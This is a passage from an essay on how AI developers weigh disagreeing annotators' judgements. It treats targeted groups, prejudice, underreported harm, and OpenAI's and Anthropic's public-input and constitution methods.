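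A developer who treats people as having claims must consider what each person stands to lose, as well as how many people are on each side. Members of the targeted group have a claim against being demeaned, and the novelist has a claim to help with her dialogue. An annotator who merely dislikes the remark may have no claim, although in a vote her judgement would count as much as anyone else's.

Claims may also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for making algorithmic decisions partly random. If one side's claim was four times as strong as the other's, a lottery could give it four chances in five. A lottery makes sense for a job or a hospital bed that only one person can have, because the weaker claimant keeps some chance. It suits the remark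 less well, because a filter that let the remark through one time in five would still expose the targeted group to it, and a user whose text was blocked could try again.

A fair process also needs rules about who takes part and how to settle disagreements, so it also raises the problem of weighting. Gabriel and Keeling's approach still has some advantage, because people who disagree about a particular remark may find it easier to agree on a procedure, especially if they choose it before they know which remarks will come up. But if the procedure ends in a vote, somebody must still decide whether the targeted group gets 20 or 50 per cent of the weight.

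### When a group's judgement is prejudiced

The annotators could split the same way over a reply that tells a couple from two different religions that they can raise happy children together. In this case, twenty of the hundred annotators belong to a strict religious community, and eighteen of them object, as do sixteen of the other eighty. Any rule that uses only the counts must treat this reply the same way as the remark, so giving the two groups equal weight would block the reply even though it is kind and harmless.

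Giving priority to the people the text is about works better here, since the reply is about the couple. Members of the community might answer that the reply also attacks their way of life. The developer then has to ask what they object to. If the reply misdescribes their beliefs, they may know this better than anyone. But if they object to such couples having the same standing as other parents, belonging to the community gives them no special insight into whether the couple's children will be happy.

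Sen requires an objective judgement to rest on observation, and applying that requirement to annotators would help. The developer could ask the objectors whether they know any families like this, or what in the reply supports their view. It should ask the majority similar questions, because the eighty annotators in the original example may have let the remark pass out of prejudice against the group it targets.

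A developer that discounts prejudiced judgements relies on its own values, such as the equal standing of all parents. If it claimed to be neutral while doing this, Argenton and Rossi's complaint about Sen's liberal bias would apply to it. It would be more honest to publish the grounds for discounting a judgement before collecting any judgements, so that people who reject those grounds can at least dispute them.

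### When a group underreports its own harm

Extra weight meant to protect a group weakens its protection when its members object less often than other people do. Suppose only two of the twenty people in the targeted group object to the remark, perhaps because they have heard so many like it, while sixteen of the other eighty do. Counting everyone equally gives 18 per cent against the remark, counting the groups equally gives 15 per cent, and counting only the targeted group gives 10 per cent.

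Annotators may have got used to bad treatment, like the rural Indian women in Sen's example, who reported little unfairness despite worse health than men. Some may also keep quiet or stay away. Fleisig and colleagues warn that members of a group may not be safe if they identify themselves and annotate data in a country that persecutes them. Reserving places for them, as some countries reserve political offices for women, would not remove that danger.

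For some harms, a developer can look for evidence that doesn't depend on annotators' ratings. If a chatbot gives career advice, the developer can submit identical work histories under men's and women's names and compare the replies. If the advice for women were systematically less ambitious, that would show unequal treatment even if no woman had objected to any reply. Each annotator may have seen only the advice for one name.

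No such measurement exists for a demeaning remark. Members of the group may have stopped noticing the insult, or they may have considered it and decided that it doesn't matter. Overruling them in the second case would be condescending. The developer could show them the sixteen outsiders' reasons and ask them to judge the remark again, which would at least distinguish the two cases.

### OpenAI's public input and Anthropic's principles

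OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in detail how the company used public judgements to revise its rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their answers in their own languages. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably want different model behaviour. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their rankings, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

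To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time on average. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The average could hide a dissatisfied minority, since it would still be about 80 per cent if 5 per cent of participants agreed with the model only 40 per cent of the time and everyone else agreed 82 per cent of the time. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec's wording.

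The researchers used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

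OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that participants ranking one prompt at a time had no reason to think about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. Public input was least likely to change the rules highest in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

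In effect, OpenAI looked for preferences that the crowd shared and then applied limits set by its own staff. It left disagreement between participants for future research, so the exercise didn't settle how much weight a targeted group should have. OpenAI suggested that later work could produce several defaults reflecting different values. In March 2026, it said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

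Anthropic avoided explicit weights in a different way when it trained models on an earlier version of its constitution. According to the company's explanation, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the model applied one principle each time it criticised a response or compared two, and applied every principle many times during training. This did not settle which principle should take priority when two conflicted. It could also create unintended weights. If each principle is equally likely to be used, a concern that appears in four principles will guide four times as many comparisons as a concern that appears in one. The same would apply to Collective Constitutional AI, where the public's principles all had the same weight.

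### What developers disclose about their annotators

OpenAI released the data from its exercise, along with summary statistics about the participants, so outsiders can recombine the rankings using methods that OpenAI did not try. But the participants were commenting on the company's rules. The release has no information about who supplies the comparisons that OpenAI uses to train its models, or how OpenAI combines them.

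This kind of information has become scarce because developers of major models have largely stopped describing their annotators, according to the analysis cited by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues add that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator for each item or give only a combined label. An outsider could not learn from either kind of dataset how a targeted group had judged a remark.

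Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to document their decisions about disagreement together, because each decision depends on the others. Recruiting members of a targeted group achieves little if a majority vote then discards their judgements. They also find that a widely used guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, overlooks disagreement. For the remark in the example, the developer could usefully disclose how many annotators belonged to the targeted group, how it recruited them, what it asked them, how much each judgement counted and what share of objections would block the remark. It could publish all of this without naming any annotators.
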